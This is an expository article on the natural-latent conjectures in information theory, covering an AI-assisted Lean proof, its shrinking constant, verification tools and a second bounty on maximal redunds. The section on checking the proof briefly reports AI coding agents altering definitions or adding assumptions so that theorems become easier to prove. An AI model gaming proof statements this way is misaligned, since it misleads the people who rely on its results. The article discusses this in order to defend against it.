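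Such a remainder can come from a typical reverse inequality. *Some Reverses of the Jensen Inequality with Applications* bounds the Jensen gap for a convex function Φ of a quantity between m and M by (Φ′(M) − Φ′(m))(M − m)/4. This bound depends on the range of the quantity and does not necessarily shrink with the errors. The approach also covered only the redundancy conditions. The mediation diagram corresponds to the distribution P(Λ) P(X1|Λ) P(X2|Λ), which for a mixed latent is generally not a mixture of the corresponding distributions for R and S.

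### Why the three simple latents are not enough

The other approach was to show that every stochastic latent has an error of at least

(1/n) min[I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1)]

for some fixed n. The conjecture would follow immediately, because one of the three simple latents would always have an error of at most n times the stochastic one. The numerical results for binary observables suggested that this might work, since the stochastic and deterministic errors rose and fell together. Harwood and Gillen assumed that all three stochastic errors were below the proposed limit and tried to derive a contradiction. They did not find one, and they thought someone more practised with information inequalities might succeed.

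A commenter then showed that the proposed lower bound is false. Let X1 and X2 be strings of 2k random bits with identical first halves and independent second halves. The shared half is an exact deterministic natural latent, so the smallest possible error is zero. But the strings share k bits of information, and each has k bits of uncertainty given the other. Each of the three simple latents therefore has an error of k bits, and no choice of n makes the lower bound true. One of the post's authors accepted the objection.

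The 4×4 block table that illustrated the exact case is also a counterexample. Its block label has no error, while the constant has an error of 0.97 bits and the two copies have errors of 0.88 and 1 bits. Both examples are consistent with the conjecture, because the best latent in each is deterministic. But they show that a general proof needs a way to isolate whatever part of the observables is shared. The constant and the copies can't do this, because they keep either none or all of an observable. This problem doesn't arise in the balanced binary case, since a single bit can't be divided into shared and private parts.

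Harwood and Gillen considered their results "moderately strong evidence" for the conjecture but had no good leads on a general proof. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might find one "in the next year or two".

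## The machine-checked proof of August 2026

Harwood and Gillen's guess about automated provers came true about seven months later. On 11 August 2026, Lorell posted a proof of the stochastic-to-deterministic conjecture after about a month's work with language models. The proof is written in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step.

The theorem states that there is a constant C with the following property. Take any two observables X1 and X2 with finitely many values, and any joint distribution over them. Then some function Γ of X1 and X2 satisfies, for every latent Λ,

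I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C [I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1)].

The code proves this for C = 1771. The left side is the total deterministic error of Γ, and the bracket is the total stochastic error of Λ, denoted S. So the best deterministic latent's error is at most 1,771 times the best stochastic latent's error. The same Γ works for every Λ because, up to relabelling, finite observables have only finitely many functions, and one of these has the smallest total error.

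### What the theorem adds to the bounty's question

The bounty was stated in terms of the largest of the three errors, while the theorem uses their sum. If each stochastic error is at most ε, their sum S is at most 3ε, so the deterministic errors add up to at most 5,313ε, and none of them can exceed that. Lorell considered the new form stronger than the original target, but using sums instead of maximums changes only the constant. Unlike the withdrawn proof, the theorem does not require every combination of values to have positive probability.

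The restriction to finite observables matters little in practice. The theorem does not cover an exact temperature, but one can round the temperature to any number of digits, because C does not depend on how many values the observables have. The latent can still be continuous, like the bias of a coin, because some latent with finitely many values has exactly the same three errors. This follows from Carathéodory's theorem, since each stochastic error is, apart from a constant fixed by the observables, an average over the latent's values of a quantity that depends only on P(X1,X2|λ).

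The size of the multiple is a more serious limitation. Wentworth and Lorell had hoped for 2ε or 3ε, and the withdrawn proof had claimed 9ε. For their standard example, 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias, the two redundancy errors add up to about 5 bits, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 8,855 bits. This bound is trivial, because a thousand rolls contain at most 2,585 bits of information. The bound is also trivial for the coin flipped in two batches of 1,000, where S is about 1 bit and a constant latent has an error of only 3.9 bits. The constant's error grows by only half a bit each time the batch length doubles, so the theorem would improve on the constant only after more than 3,500 doublings.

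Even so, because the constant is finite, the theorem rules out, for the best deterministic latent, the unlimited growth in relative error that broke the resampling lemma. The bound also meets two of the bounty's other conditions, since it shrinks to zero with the stochastic error and holds for errors of any size.

Together with the translation theorems, the result also shows how Γ is related to Λ. Since Λ is a mediator and Γ a redund,

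H(Γ|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ 1772 S.

In the other direction, Γ is a mediator and Λ satisfies stochastic redundancy. The independent latents condition holds exactly because Γ is a function of the observables, and the same kind of argument gives

I(Λ;X1,X2|Γ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Γ) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) ≤ 1772 S.

When S is small enough, Λ therefore nearly determines Γ, and Γ contains nearly all of Λ's information about the observables. The rest of Λ is noise, as in the exact case.

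The theorem does not provide a practical way to find Γ. In principle one can try every grouping of the joint outcomes, but two observables with four values each already allow about 10 billion groupings. Lorell wrote that a constructive proof would be very welcome.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. In Lean, a theorem's statement is a type, and a proof is code that has this type. For example, a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is a function that takes a proof of A and a proof of B and returns them in the opposite order. A small program called the kernel checks the proof by working out the code's type by fixed rules and comparing it with the statement.

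People rarely write such code by hand. They generate it with tactics, which are commands such as "simplify" or "split into cases". A faulty tactic can't get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. The same protection applies when a language model writes the proof. In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) therefore consider the design a natural fit for mathematics done with AI. Checking a candidate proof takes little computation, even though finding one may take a huge search.

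Two things could still go wrong inside Lean. The first is that its logic could be inconsistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) starts from the known result that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals (very large infinite sets) is consistent. It then proves that the two systems have the same theorems in second-order arithmetic, a language for whole numbers and sets of whole numbers that can also express statements about real numbers. Lorell's theorem fits into this language because it concerns finite tables of real numbers, and an inconsistency that undermined it would also undermine much of set theory.

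The other danger is a bug in the kernel. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, mentions a soundness bug, one that could let the kernel accept a false theorem. The bug's post-mortem is dated 1 August 2026, ten days before Lorell's post. The usual defence is to run the same proof through kernels written by different people in different languages. Slides from Lean (2026) list several such kernels and point out that disagreements between them reveal bugs that no single kernel would catch.

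### A month with language models

Lorell first hoped to repair the 2025 proof but found the problem "infuriatingly hard". The month before the post was spent trying various ways of using the strongest available language models, mainly to translate mathematics into Lean and search for proofs there. In this kind of work, a model usually writes Lean code, Lean reports the errors, and the model revises the code until it passes. A person checks that the formal statement is the intended one. Garg (2026) used this process in *EconCSLib* to formalize 11 papers in economics and computation.

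Lean's feedback was especially valuable for this problem. Readers of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* had congratulated Wentworth and Lorell on their 2025 proof, and almost two months passed before Gillen and Harwood reported the flaw. Lean would have rejected the faulty approximation, because it requires an explicit inequality at that step, and the inequality the proof needed does not hold for all distributions. Language models easily produce plausible arguments with such gaps. One reader who tried the same project with a model gave up after about three weeks because it was unclear how much of the argument was real.

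Lorell compared the approach to that of Resolution, a nonprofit founded by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus to automate theoretical and empirical alignment work. Its founders argue that theory suits automation because proofs filter out false progress better than most experiments do. They also think current models are worse than the best human researchers at judging which theorems are worth proving. That difficulty did not arise here because Wentworth and Lorell had published the statement almost 16 months earlier.

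### Checking that nobody cheated

Lean code can create a misleading impression of success. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof and allows the rest of the file to compile. Code can also declare extra axioms, redefine notation, or try to add theorems without sending them through the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and describes four increasingly strict checks:

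| Check | What it rules out | What one still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The code compiles | Gaps in the theorem's own proof | The imported files |
| List of axioms | Placeholders and invented axioms anywhere the proof depends on | That no code bypassed the kernel |
| Replay of the stored proofs | Theorems added without the kernel's approval | That no code changed how Lean reads the statement |
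| Comparator | Altered definitions or notation, and malicious code in the build | The reference statement, the tool itself, and at least one kernel |

The axiom check works because Lean records every axiom that a proof uses, directly or through other results, and treats `sorry` as one. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three:

- two statements that imply each other are equal;
- equivalent objects become equal when one groups them into classes;
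- one can choose an element from any collection that is not empty.

The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* describes these as consistent and warns that a single false axiom would make every proof built on it worthless.

The discussion under Lorell's post includes one detailed axiom audit, by Claude Opus 5. It covered the first improved version of the code, in which another contributor had lowered the constant to 698. The model rebuilt the project in a clean copy, completed all 8,734 build steps, and found no placeholders and no axioms beyond the standard three. Every proof was valid, but the headline constant of 698 appeared only in an internal theorem, while the main theorems meant for outside use still had 1771.

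Another reader asked two language models to look for exploits in Lorell's code and to compare the formal theorem with the intended one. Neither model found a problem. This is weaker evidence. Someone replied that a model reading AI-written text might start to reason like the model that wrote it. Garg has a similar concern about EconCSLib, where one model judges whether another model's translation is faithful and could make the same mistakes.

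### An independent version of the statement

A more convincing check came from a reader who had formalized the conjecture without AI before Lorell's post. This reader's definitions differed somewhat from Lorell's, so deriving one version from the other took a small amount of additional code. With that code, Lorell's proof also proved the reader's statement of the conjecture.

The reader then ran the result through comparator, a program that judges a proof against a statement from someone else. According to leanprover's *Comparator* (2025), the tool's documentation, the process is as follows:

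1. A trusted person writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. The other party supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a full proof.
3. Comparator builds each file in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps malicious code away from the rest of the computer, and exports the results.
4. It checks that the theorem in the solution is identical to the one in the challenge, including every definition that the statement relies on.
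5. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and then replays the proof through the kernel.

Under this arrangement, the reader did not have to trust any AI output. The models could have written the proof in any way, but they had no influence over the challenge file. The bridging code is also evidence that Lorell's statement is correct. If a mistake in Lorell's definitions had made the theorem too easy, getting from it to a correct version would probably have been as hard as the original problem.

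Manifund's grant proposal *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean* would extend this division of labour to other alignment theory, with a person writing the statements and AI mostly writing the proofs. Its author had seen the programming agent Claude Code change definitions to make a theorem easier to prove. The reader who checked Lorell's proof had also seen models add assumptions for the same reason.

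### Why someone still has to read the statement

None of these tools can check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's example is a one-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

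A formal statement that is true but weaker than the claim is a more dangerous mistake than a false one, because a false statement has no proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of those 290 does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In one of these papers, OpenAI claims to prove a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

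Lorell's theorem could have gone wrong in similar ways. If the code allowed a different C for each distribution, the claim would be nearly trivial, but the statement would differ only in the order of "for every" and "there exists". An assumption that all probabilities are positive would also be easy to overlook. Lean's mathematical library sets both division by zero and the logarithm of zero to zero, so a careless definition of the Kullback-Leibler divergence can give zero where the true value is infinite. This does not affect the natural latent conditions, because each diagram's distribution gives positive probability to everything that can actually happen, but the kernel would not have detected the problem if it did.

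This statement is short and needs finite probability distributions, entropy and conditional mutual information, all of which are finite sums. By comparison, the recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Another participant in the discussion read Lorell's top-level statements and the custom definitions they use, and found them correct. This check and the independent formalization make a mismatch unlikely, so the conjecture can be regarded as proved.

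### A proof that nobody had read

Lorell did not include a prose version of the proof, calling it "not suitable for even impolite human company", and also declined to explain where the number 1771 comes from. Lorell had not studied the proof's internals closely and described this as both a drawback and an advantage of using Lean. Readers can rely on the theorem without understanding the proof, but they then learn nothing about natural latents from it. The 2025 proof was wrong, but it at least suggested why the conjecture should hold.

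A few of the ingredients are known from the Claude Opus 5 audit, which lists Hölder's inequality and maximal correlation among the main tools of the first improved version. Maximal correlation is the largest correlation that any function of X1 can have with any function of X2. It equals 1 exactly when both observables determine some shared, non-constant label, such as the block label in the exact case. When the observables only nearly share a label, it is slightly below 1. Because it changes gradually, it is a plausible replacement for the exact label, which a few tiny probabilities can destroy.

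One reader asked why the problem was so "cursed" and suggested two explanations. The proof might be short when written in terms of a theory that nobody has developed yet, in which case the Lean code could contain hints of that theory's concepts. Or the conjecture might be unnatural and provable only by an equally artificial argument, in which case the code might help in finding a better conjecture. Lorell had no answer but hoped that a simpler proof would provide one.

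The size of the constant C also matters. Someone who asked how small it had to be was told that a proof with a nearly optimal constant should reveal much more about the structure of the problem. If the best possible constant were 2, a proof with a constant of 500 would probably rely on steps that have little to do with why the theorem is true. Another reader promised to spend as long as it took to understand the proof, but only once someone had found one with a small constant.

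More readable versions followed as the constant came down. One contributor combined several people's work into a single new Lean proof and published it with a blueprint, which states the definitions and lemmas in ordinary mathematical language and links them to the code. The project also has a conventional written proof, with a constant of 2, for observables that each take only two values.

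## How small the constant can be and which stronger versions fail

The smallest constant C for which the stochastic-to-deterministic theorem is true lies between 2 and 7. Lorell's proof of August 2026 showed that 1771 is large enough. By late August other contributors had lowered this to 698, then 517 and then 96. One of them later combined several people's work into a new Lean proof with a constant below 7. Another participant opened a Manifold prediction market on how low the constant would get by the end of September, with two extra weeks for checking proofs.

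The lower constant makes the theorem informative in cases where it used to be trivial. For a coin of unknown bias flipped in two equal batches, the total stochastic error of the bias is about 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error below 7 bits. With 1,000 flips per batch, a constant latent is still better than that, at 3.9 bits. But the constant latent's error grows with the batch length and passes 7 bits at about 75,000 flips per batch. With C = 1771, it would have taken more than 3,500 doublings of the batch length for the error to pass the theorem's bound.

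The bounty's question was about the largest of the three errors, and the bound is looser when stated that way. If each stochastic error is at most ε, their sum is at most 3ε, so the new theorem guarantees only that each deterministic error is below 21ε. The withdrawn proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* was supposed to give a bound of 9ε.

### Maximal correlation and Hölder's inequality

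The proof with a constant of 698 uses maximal correlation, the largest correlation between a function of X1 and a function of X2. For two fair bits that disagree with probability q, the maximal correlation is 1 − 2q.

The earlier pair of nearly identical million-bit strings is a harder test, because a search for exact blocks misses all the information they share. Their maximal correlation is 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰, which correctly indicates that the strings almost share a label.

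The other main tool is Hölder's inequality, which limits the average of a product:

E|FG| ≤ (E|F|^a)^(1/a) (E|G|^b)^(1/b), where 1/a + 1/b = 1.

With a = b = 2, this is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. A larger a gives more weight to rare, very large values of F and less to those of G. This flexibility probably helps here, because rare outcomes with extreme probability ratios broke the 2025 proof.

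A proof with a nearly optimal constant would be more informative. Each inequality in a chain usually loses something, and the losses multiply, so if the final constant is almost the best possible, every step must be almost an equality for the worst distributions. The steps would then show what makes those distributions hard.

For two binary observables, a proof checked in Lean shows that a constant of 2 is enough. Harwood and Gillen had already found a binary pair with a ratio of about 1.82, so 2 is at most 10% larger than the smallest constant that works in this case.

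### Why the constant must be larger than 2

To show that C is at least some number k, one needs a distribution and a stochastic latent for which every deterministic latent has at least k times the total error. Lorell's experiments kept producing a ratio of about 1.838, and Lorell thought the true constant was probably close to that. Other contributors then found distributions with higher ratios. One contributor proved a lower bound of 1.948 in Lean, and the record soon rose to 1.96. A participant wondered whether the constant was exactly 2, but a further proof showed that it is larger.

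That proof uses an explicit distribution built on 30 points arranged in a circle. The proof is a computer calculation done outside Lean, with exact fractions and interval arithmetic. Interval arithmetic replaces each irrational number, such as a logarithm, with a range certain to contain it, so rounding can't produce a false inequality. There are about 8 × 10²³ ways to divide 30 points into groups, far too many to compare one by one.

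A simpler circle shows why deterministic latents work poorly on this shape. Suppose X1 is a random position on a ring of 15 positions, and X2 is equally likely to be the same position or the next one clockwise. The 30 possible joint outcomes also form a ring, in which neighbouring outcomes share either X1 or X2. The best deterministic latent cuts this ring into ten arcs of three outcomes each. Someone who sees only one observable can't always tell which side of a cut the outcome is on, which adds 0.67 bits of error. X1 and X2 are also slightly correlated within each arc, which brings the total error to 0.92 bits.

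A stochastic latent can give a blurred position instead of making sharp cuts. Suppose this position is the true outcome 47% of the time, one of its two neighbours another 47%, and one of the next two outcomes the remaining 6%. The total error is then about 0.67 bits. The ratio in this example is only about 1.4, so a ratio above 2 requires a more carefully chosen distribution.

A constant of 2 is enough for two binary observables, so the lower bound also shows that larger tables can require a larger constant.

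### A version that caps the mediation error

One contributor disliked the use of a sum in the theorem. A sum allows the deterministic latent to be a much worse mediator than the original, provided that its total error is small enough. The contributor wanted a stronger theorem with no such trade. It would say that there is a constant K such that, for every latent Λ, some function Γ of the observables satisfies both

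I(X1;X2|Γ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ)

and

H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ K [I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1)].

This version is false. A language model supplied a counterexample that uses only two bits. Let X1 be a fair coin flip and X2 a copy of X1 that is wrong with probability q. The latent Λ is a copy of X1 with probability p and blank otherwise, chosen independently of X1 and X2.

Λ explains none of the dependence between X1 and X2 when it is blank, so its mediation error is (1 − p) I(X1;X2). Its redundancy error is p h(q), where h(q) is the entropy of a coin with probability q of heads. This error arises only when Λ is a copy of X1 and is predicted from X2 alone.

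The two simplest deterministic latents are the constant and the copy, whose errors Harwood had calculated for any pair of observables. With q = 10% and p = 1%, the errors are as follows, in bits:

| Latent | Mediation error | Sum of redundancy errors |
|---|---|---|
| Λ | 0.526 | 0.0047 |
| Constant | 0.531 | 0 |
| Copy of X1 | 0 | 0.469 |

The constant function narrowly fails to meet the cap. Every other function of the two bits has redundancy errors that total at least h(q), or 0.469 bits, by the argument about four outcomes in a square that we used for two coin flips. Any function that meets the cap is therefore at least 100 times as bad as Λ on redundancy. In general the ratio is at least 1/p, so no K is large enough for every p.

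This happens because random latents can mix strategies. Λ uses a coin to choose between the constant and the copy, so its errors are weighted averages of their errors, and changing p can produce any point on the line between the two. A deterministic latent is a function of the observables, so it can't use a coin this way. Four outcomes can be grouped in only 15 ways, so deterministic latents provide at most 15 separate points, and the cap can fall just short of one of them. Including the coin's outcome in Γ doesn't help enough, because it would add h(p) bits to each redundancy error, and h(p)/p grows without limit as p shrinks.

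The example doesn't threaten the theorem about sums. The constant's total error is almost the same as that of Λ.

### Weaker caps and weighted sums

An obvious repair lets the mediation error grow by up to a factor C′ larger than 1. The two-bit example does not refute this relaxed version, because the constant latent meets the relaxed cap whenever p is at most 1 − 1/C′, and for larger p the ratio is less than C′/(C′ − 1). With C′ = 2, for instance, the ratio never exceeds 2.

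But the coin of unknown bias rules out this repair. The bias is a perfect mediator, so its mediation error is zero. Any multiple of zero is zero, so Γ would have to be a perfect mediator too. Whenever a group of outcomes leaves both batches' head counts uncertain, the two counts remain dependent, so each group in Γ must fix the count of at least one batch. That exact count is hard to predict from the other batch. If Γ copies the count from a batch of 1,000 flips, its redundancy error is about 6 bits, and the redundancy error of any perfect mediator of this kind keeps growing as the batches get longer. The redundancy errors of the bias stay at about 1 bit in total, so again no K is large enough.

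A fixed allowance η works for both examples. The requirement on mediation becomes

I(X1;X2|Γ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + η.

In the two-bit example, the constant is allowed once p is at most η/I(X1;X2), so the ratio can't exceed I(X1;X2)/η. For the coin of unknown bias, rounding the frequency of heads in the first batch finely enough keeps the mediation error below η, and the penalty for doing so levels off as the batches get longer. However, the allowance doesn't shrink when the stochastic error does, and the bounty's terms excluded remainders of this kind.

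Another option is to keep the sum but change how much mediation counts. For a positive weight w, one compares the smallest value of

w I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2)

over functions Γ with the smallest value of

w I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1)

over all latents Λ. This avoids the two-bit counterexample because a point on the line between two latents never has a lower weighted sum than both ends.

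The proved theorem is the case w = 1. It implies the claim for any other fixed w, with C multiplied by the larger of w and 1/w. For example, if mediation counts ten times as much as redundancy, a constant of 70 is enough. No single constant works for every w, because a large enough w would force Γ to be a perfect mediator for the coin of unknown bias, with the growing error calculated above. It is not yet known how slowly the constant can grow with w.

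### More than two observables

Everything so far concerns two observables, but most systems have many parts. With n observables, mediation means that all of them are independent given the latent. The error is

H(X1|Λ) + … + H(Xn|Λ) − H(X1,…,Xn|Λ).

Redundancy is less clear-cut because its definition depends on how many observables should be enough to recover the latent's information. Weak redundancy requires that any n − 1 of the n observables be enough, while strong redundancy requires that any single one be enough. The two conditions are the same when n = 2.

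Wentworth and Lorell used weak redundancy in their first general theorems. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* later adopted strong redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell's main translation theorem also uses it, although they need it for only two of the observables.

The weak and strong redundancy errors differ greatly for 2,000 single flips of a coin of unknown bias. Someone who has seen 1,999 flips learns about 0.0004 bits about the bias from the last one, so each weak redundancy error is tiny. But someone who has seen one flip would learn about 4.6 bits from the rest, so the bias fails strong redundancy badly. The earlier examples avoid this problem by grouping the flips into two long batches.

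Many everyday concepts fall between strong and weak redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general properties of dogs as a natural latent between individual dogs. A reader of their post pointed out that neither condition suits a single dog and its atoms. Strong redundancy is too strict, since one atom doesn't show that it belongs to a dog. Weak redundancy is too loose, since a fact recorded in just two atoms meets it by surviving the loss of either one. People can recognize a dog from a moderate part of it, such as its head.

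A contributor has extended the stochastic-to-deterministic theorem to any number of observables, with a proof in Lean. As in the original theorem, the bound compares sums of errors, but the constant depends on the number of observables. The contributor meant to prove the strong version, but noticed only after reading and approving the formal definitions that they described weak redundancy. An updated proof covers both conditions and everything in between, where any fixed number of observables may be missing.

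This extension was not certain to work, because maximal correlation is defined for a pair of observables and the version of Hölder's inequality in the 698 proof handles a product of two factors. A language model's review of that proof had included a warning that the method might not extend easily.

The example of 2,000 coin flips suggests that the constant must grow with the number of observables, at least for weak redundancy. The bias is a perfect mediator, and its 2,000 weak redundancy errors total about 0.7 bits. The obvious deterministic replacement is the overall frequency of heads, rounded into equal ranges. Each boundary between ranges can add as much as 1 bit to the sum of redundancy errors, because any flip might determine which side the frequency falls on. Wider ranges have fewer boundaries but leave more correlation among the flips. The best compromise is about 14 ranges, with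 a total error of about 15 bits, roughly 20 times that of the bias. For longer sequences, this total grows roughly as the cube root of the number of flips, while the bias's total stays the same.

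## The second bounty: is there a largest piece of shared information?

Many pairs of observables have no good natural latent, because nothing that can be read off either observable explains all the connection between them. On 6 May 2025, in *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, Wentworth and Lorell asked whether such pairs still have a largest piece of shared information, one that contains every other piece. They conjectured that every pair does, up to small errors. The conjecture is false as stated, because many pieces that are each almost shared can combine into something far from shared.

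### The three conditions and the terms

A redund with error ε is a variable Γ that satisfies the two stochastic redundancy conditions, I(Γ;X1|X2) ≤ ε and I(Γ;X2|X1) ≤ ε. It does not have to satisfy mediation. Write X for the two observables together. The conjecture claims that there is a constant C such that, for any X1 and X2 and any ε, some variable Ω meets three conditions:

- Ω is itself a redund: I(Ω;X1|X2) ≤ Cε and I(Ω;X2|X1) ≤ Cε;
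- Ω is maximal: I(Γ;X|Ω) ≤ Cε for every redund Γ with error at most ε;
- the observables nearly determine Ω: H(Ω|X) ≤ Cε.

The second condition means that once Ω is known, no redund has much to add about the observables.

Each of the first two conditions is easy to meet alone. A constant is a perfect redund. A copy of X2 is always maximal, since I(Γ;X|X2) equals I(Γ;X1|X2), which is at most ε for every redund. The copy also meets the third condition with no error, but it usually contains private information that X1 does not reveal, so it fails the first condition. The difficulty is removing the private information without losing anything that some redund contains.

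Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof. A proof with a good enough bound would also have settled the first conjecture, so it could earn the $500 for that one too. The rules on error bounds and counterexamples were the same as for the first bounty, so errors of 2ε or 3ε were acceptable. They might also split the money among people who posted important intermediate steps. In August 2025, when they believed they had proved the first conjecture themselves, they reduced the total to $500.

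They also expected the result to be the starting point for a new version of the Telephone Theorem and to make natural latents easier to compute numerically.

### The exact case and Gács-Körner common information

The conjecture is true when ε is zero, by the earlier argument about linked rows and columns in a table. The same argument can be put in terms of a graph with one point for each value of X1 and one for each value of X2, where two points are joined if the values can occur together. An exact redund Γ has the same distribution given any value in a connected component, so Γ depends on the observables only through the component.

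Let Ω be the label of the component. Either observable determines Ω, and no exact redund adds information once Ω is known, so Ω meets all three conditions without error. In the 4×4 block table, the components are the two blocks. The same component label works for every exact redund, unlike the label in the earlier proof for exact natural latents, which depended on the latent.

Information theorists have studied this label since 1973, when Peter Gács and János Körner arrived at it from a communication problem. Two people watch a long series of independent draws from the same table. One sees only the X1 values and the other only the X2 values, and they can't communicate. Each computes a result from their own series, and the two results must agree with a probability that approaches 1 as the series gets longer. Gács and Körner asked how many bits per draw such a result can have.

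The answer is the entropy of the component label, called the Gács-Körner common information, which Banerjee and Griffith (2015) review in *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information*. It is also the largest amount of information about the observables that any exact redund can carry. Even with unlimited draws, the two people can't extract anything beyond the label.

Like exact natural latents, this quantity does not survive even slight noise. In an example from *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, X2 is a copy of a fair bit X1, so the common information is 1 bit. If an unrelated bit replaces the copy 1% of the time, the common information drops to zero, although the mutual information is still 0.955 bits. The conjecture was an attempt to define a common part that would survive such noise.

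One reader of the bounty suggested combining all the redunds into a single variable. Wentworth and Lorell replied that this works in the exact case but needs some modification in the approximate case, because the combined variable would have far more entropy given the observables than any single redund. Another post, *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs*, uses the same idea to show that a redund with the greatest possible entropy is maximal. Suppose Z is such a redund, Y is any other redund, and each observable determines both exactly. Then the pair (Z,Y) is also a redund, so it can't have more entropy than Z, which means Z must determine Y.

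The argument relies on a pair of redunds also being a redund. With approximate redunds, the errors can add up, so a pair may have an error of 2ε and a collection of a hundred an error of 100ε. Both counterexamples to the conjecture rely on this accumulation of error.

### Why a proof would have won both bounties

Suppose the maximal redund conjecture were true, and let Λ be a stochastic natural latent with error ε. The maximal redund Ω would then be a deterministic natural latent. Its redundancy errors follow directly from the first and third conditions:

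H(Ω|X2) = I(Ω;X1|X2) + H(Ω|X) ≤ 2Cε,

and H(Ω|X1) has the same bound. For mediation, the chain rule gives

I(X1;X2|Ω) ≤ I(X1;Λ|Ω) + I(X1;X2|Λ,Ω).

The first term on the right is at most Cε, because Λ is a redund and Ω is maximal. The second is at most I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Ω|X2), which is at most ε + 2Cε. So the mediation error of Ω is at most (3C + 1)ε, and the first conjecture would follow with a constant of 3C + 1. A reader posted a longer argument of this kind in the discussion but was unsure of some of its steps.

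The first conjecture does not imply the second. The first, which Lorell proved in August 2026, concerns only observables that have a stochastic natural latent with error ε. The second is that Ω exists for all observables, including those whose best natural latent has an error much larger than ε. A counterexample to the second can therefore be consistent with the first.

### Many independent noisy pairs

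A reader proposed the first counterexample in 2025, in the discussion of the bounty, after spending a while on the same problem in separate work. They recognized the conjecture as a generalization of Gács-Körner common information and were pessimistic about a proof, because information theorists had long looked for a good definition of redundant information and had found only special cases and ad hoc measures.

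Related research supports that pessimism. One branch, partial information decomposition, tries to split what several sources reveal about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 19 approaches since 2010 and finds no consensus on which is best. Some of the properties researchers want from a decomposition contradict each other.

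However, impossibility results from this field don't transfer directly to the conjecture. Banerjee and Griffith proved that when two sources are independent, no measure of redundancy based on common information can avoid negative terms in the decomposition. But independent observables are no problem for the conjecture, because a constant is then a maximal redund. When someone linked to a possibly relevant impossibility result in the discussion, Wentworth and Lorell similarly replied that Ω only has to contain the information in other redunds, which may be less than all the redundancy in the system.

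The pessimistic reader first suggested a numerical test:

1. Choose a wide variety of joint distributions.
2. For each one, train a function Ω to have as much entropy as possible while remaining a redund.
3. Train other redunds to be as different as possible from one another, or from Ω.
4. Check whether Ω still contains what the other redunds say about the observables.

The reader then found a counterexample by hand. It starts with what the comment calls "toxic" shared information, which can't be separated from private information. An example is a pair of fair bits that disagree with probability p. Anything that captures most of what the two bits share also captures some noise that belongs to only one of them.

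Now let X1 and X2 each consist of n bits, where the bits in each position form an independent noisy pair. A copy of X1's bit in any one position is a redund with error h(p), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. This gives n unrelated redunds. A maximal redund has to contain most of the information in each of them, so it should include some private information from each pair. Its total error would then grow with n, while ε stays at h(p).

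The reader pointed out that this argument doesn't rule out some cleverly blurred Ω that contains most of each redund while its private information becomes negligible. The reader thought such an Ω was obviously impossible but that proving so might be annoying, and included in the comment a proof attempt by OpenAI's o3 model, which the reader had not verified.

### Closing the gap

Gács and Körner's theorem gives one reason to believe the reader. In a long series of noisy pairs, the two people can't agree on any positive number of bits per pair, however they process their data. A complete argument needs one fact about how errors add up and another about a single pair.

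The first fact is that the errors of Ω are at least the sum of its errors for the separate pairs. Let Ai and Bi be the bits of X1 and X2 in position i. Then

I(Ω;X1|X2) ≥ I(Ω;A1|B1) + … + I(Ω;An|Bn),

because the bits of X1 are independent of each other once X2 is known, and what Ω reveals about several independent quantities is at least the sum of what it reveals about each. The same holds with X1 and X2 exchanged.

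The second fact is that, for a single noisy pair, no latent with negligible redundancy errors can explain much of the connection between the two bits. This follows from a cryptography paper, *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling* (Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran, 2012). The paper studies how two people who hold correlated data can use it to generate samples of other correlated variables, without either learning more about the other's samples than their own reveal. Its main tool is the "region of tension", the set of all combinations of the two redundancy errors and the mediation error that some latent can achieve, together with all larger combinations.

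They proved that this region is closed, meaning it includes its boundary. So if latents existed with redundancy errors approaching zero and mediation errors below some level m, the region would also contain a point with no redundancy error and a mediation error of at most m. But a latent with no redundancy error depends only on the component label. A noisy pair has only one component, so the mediation error of such a latent is all the information the two bits share, 1 − h(p).

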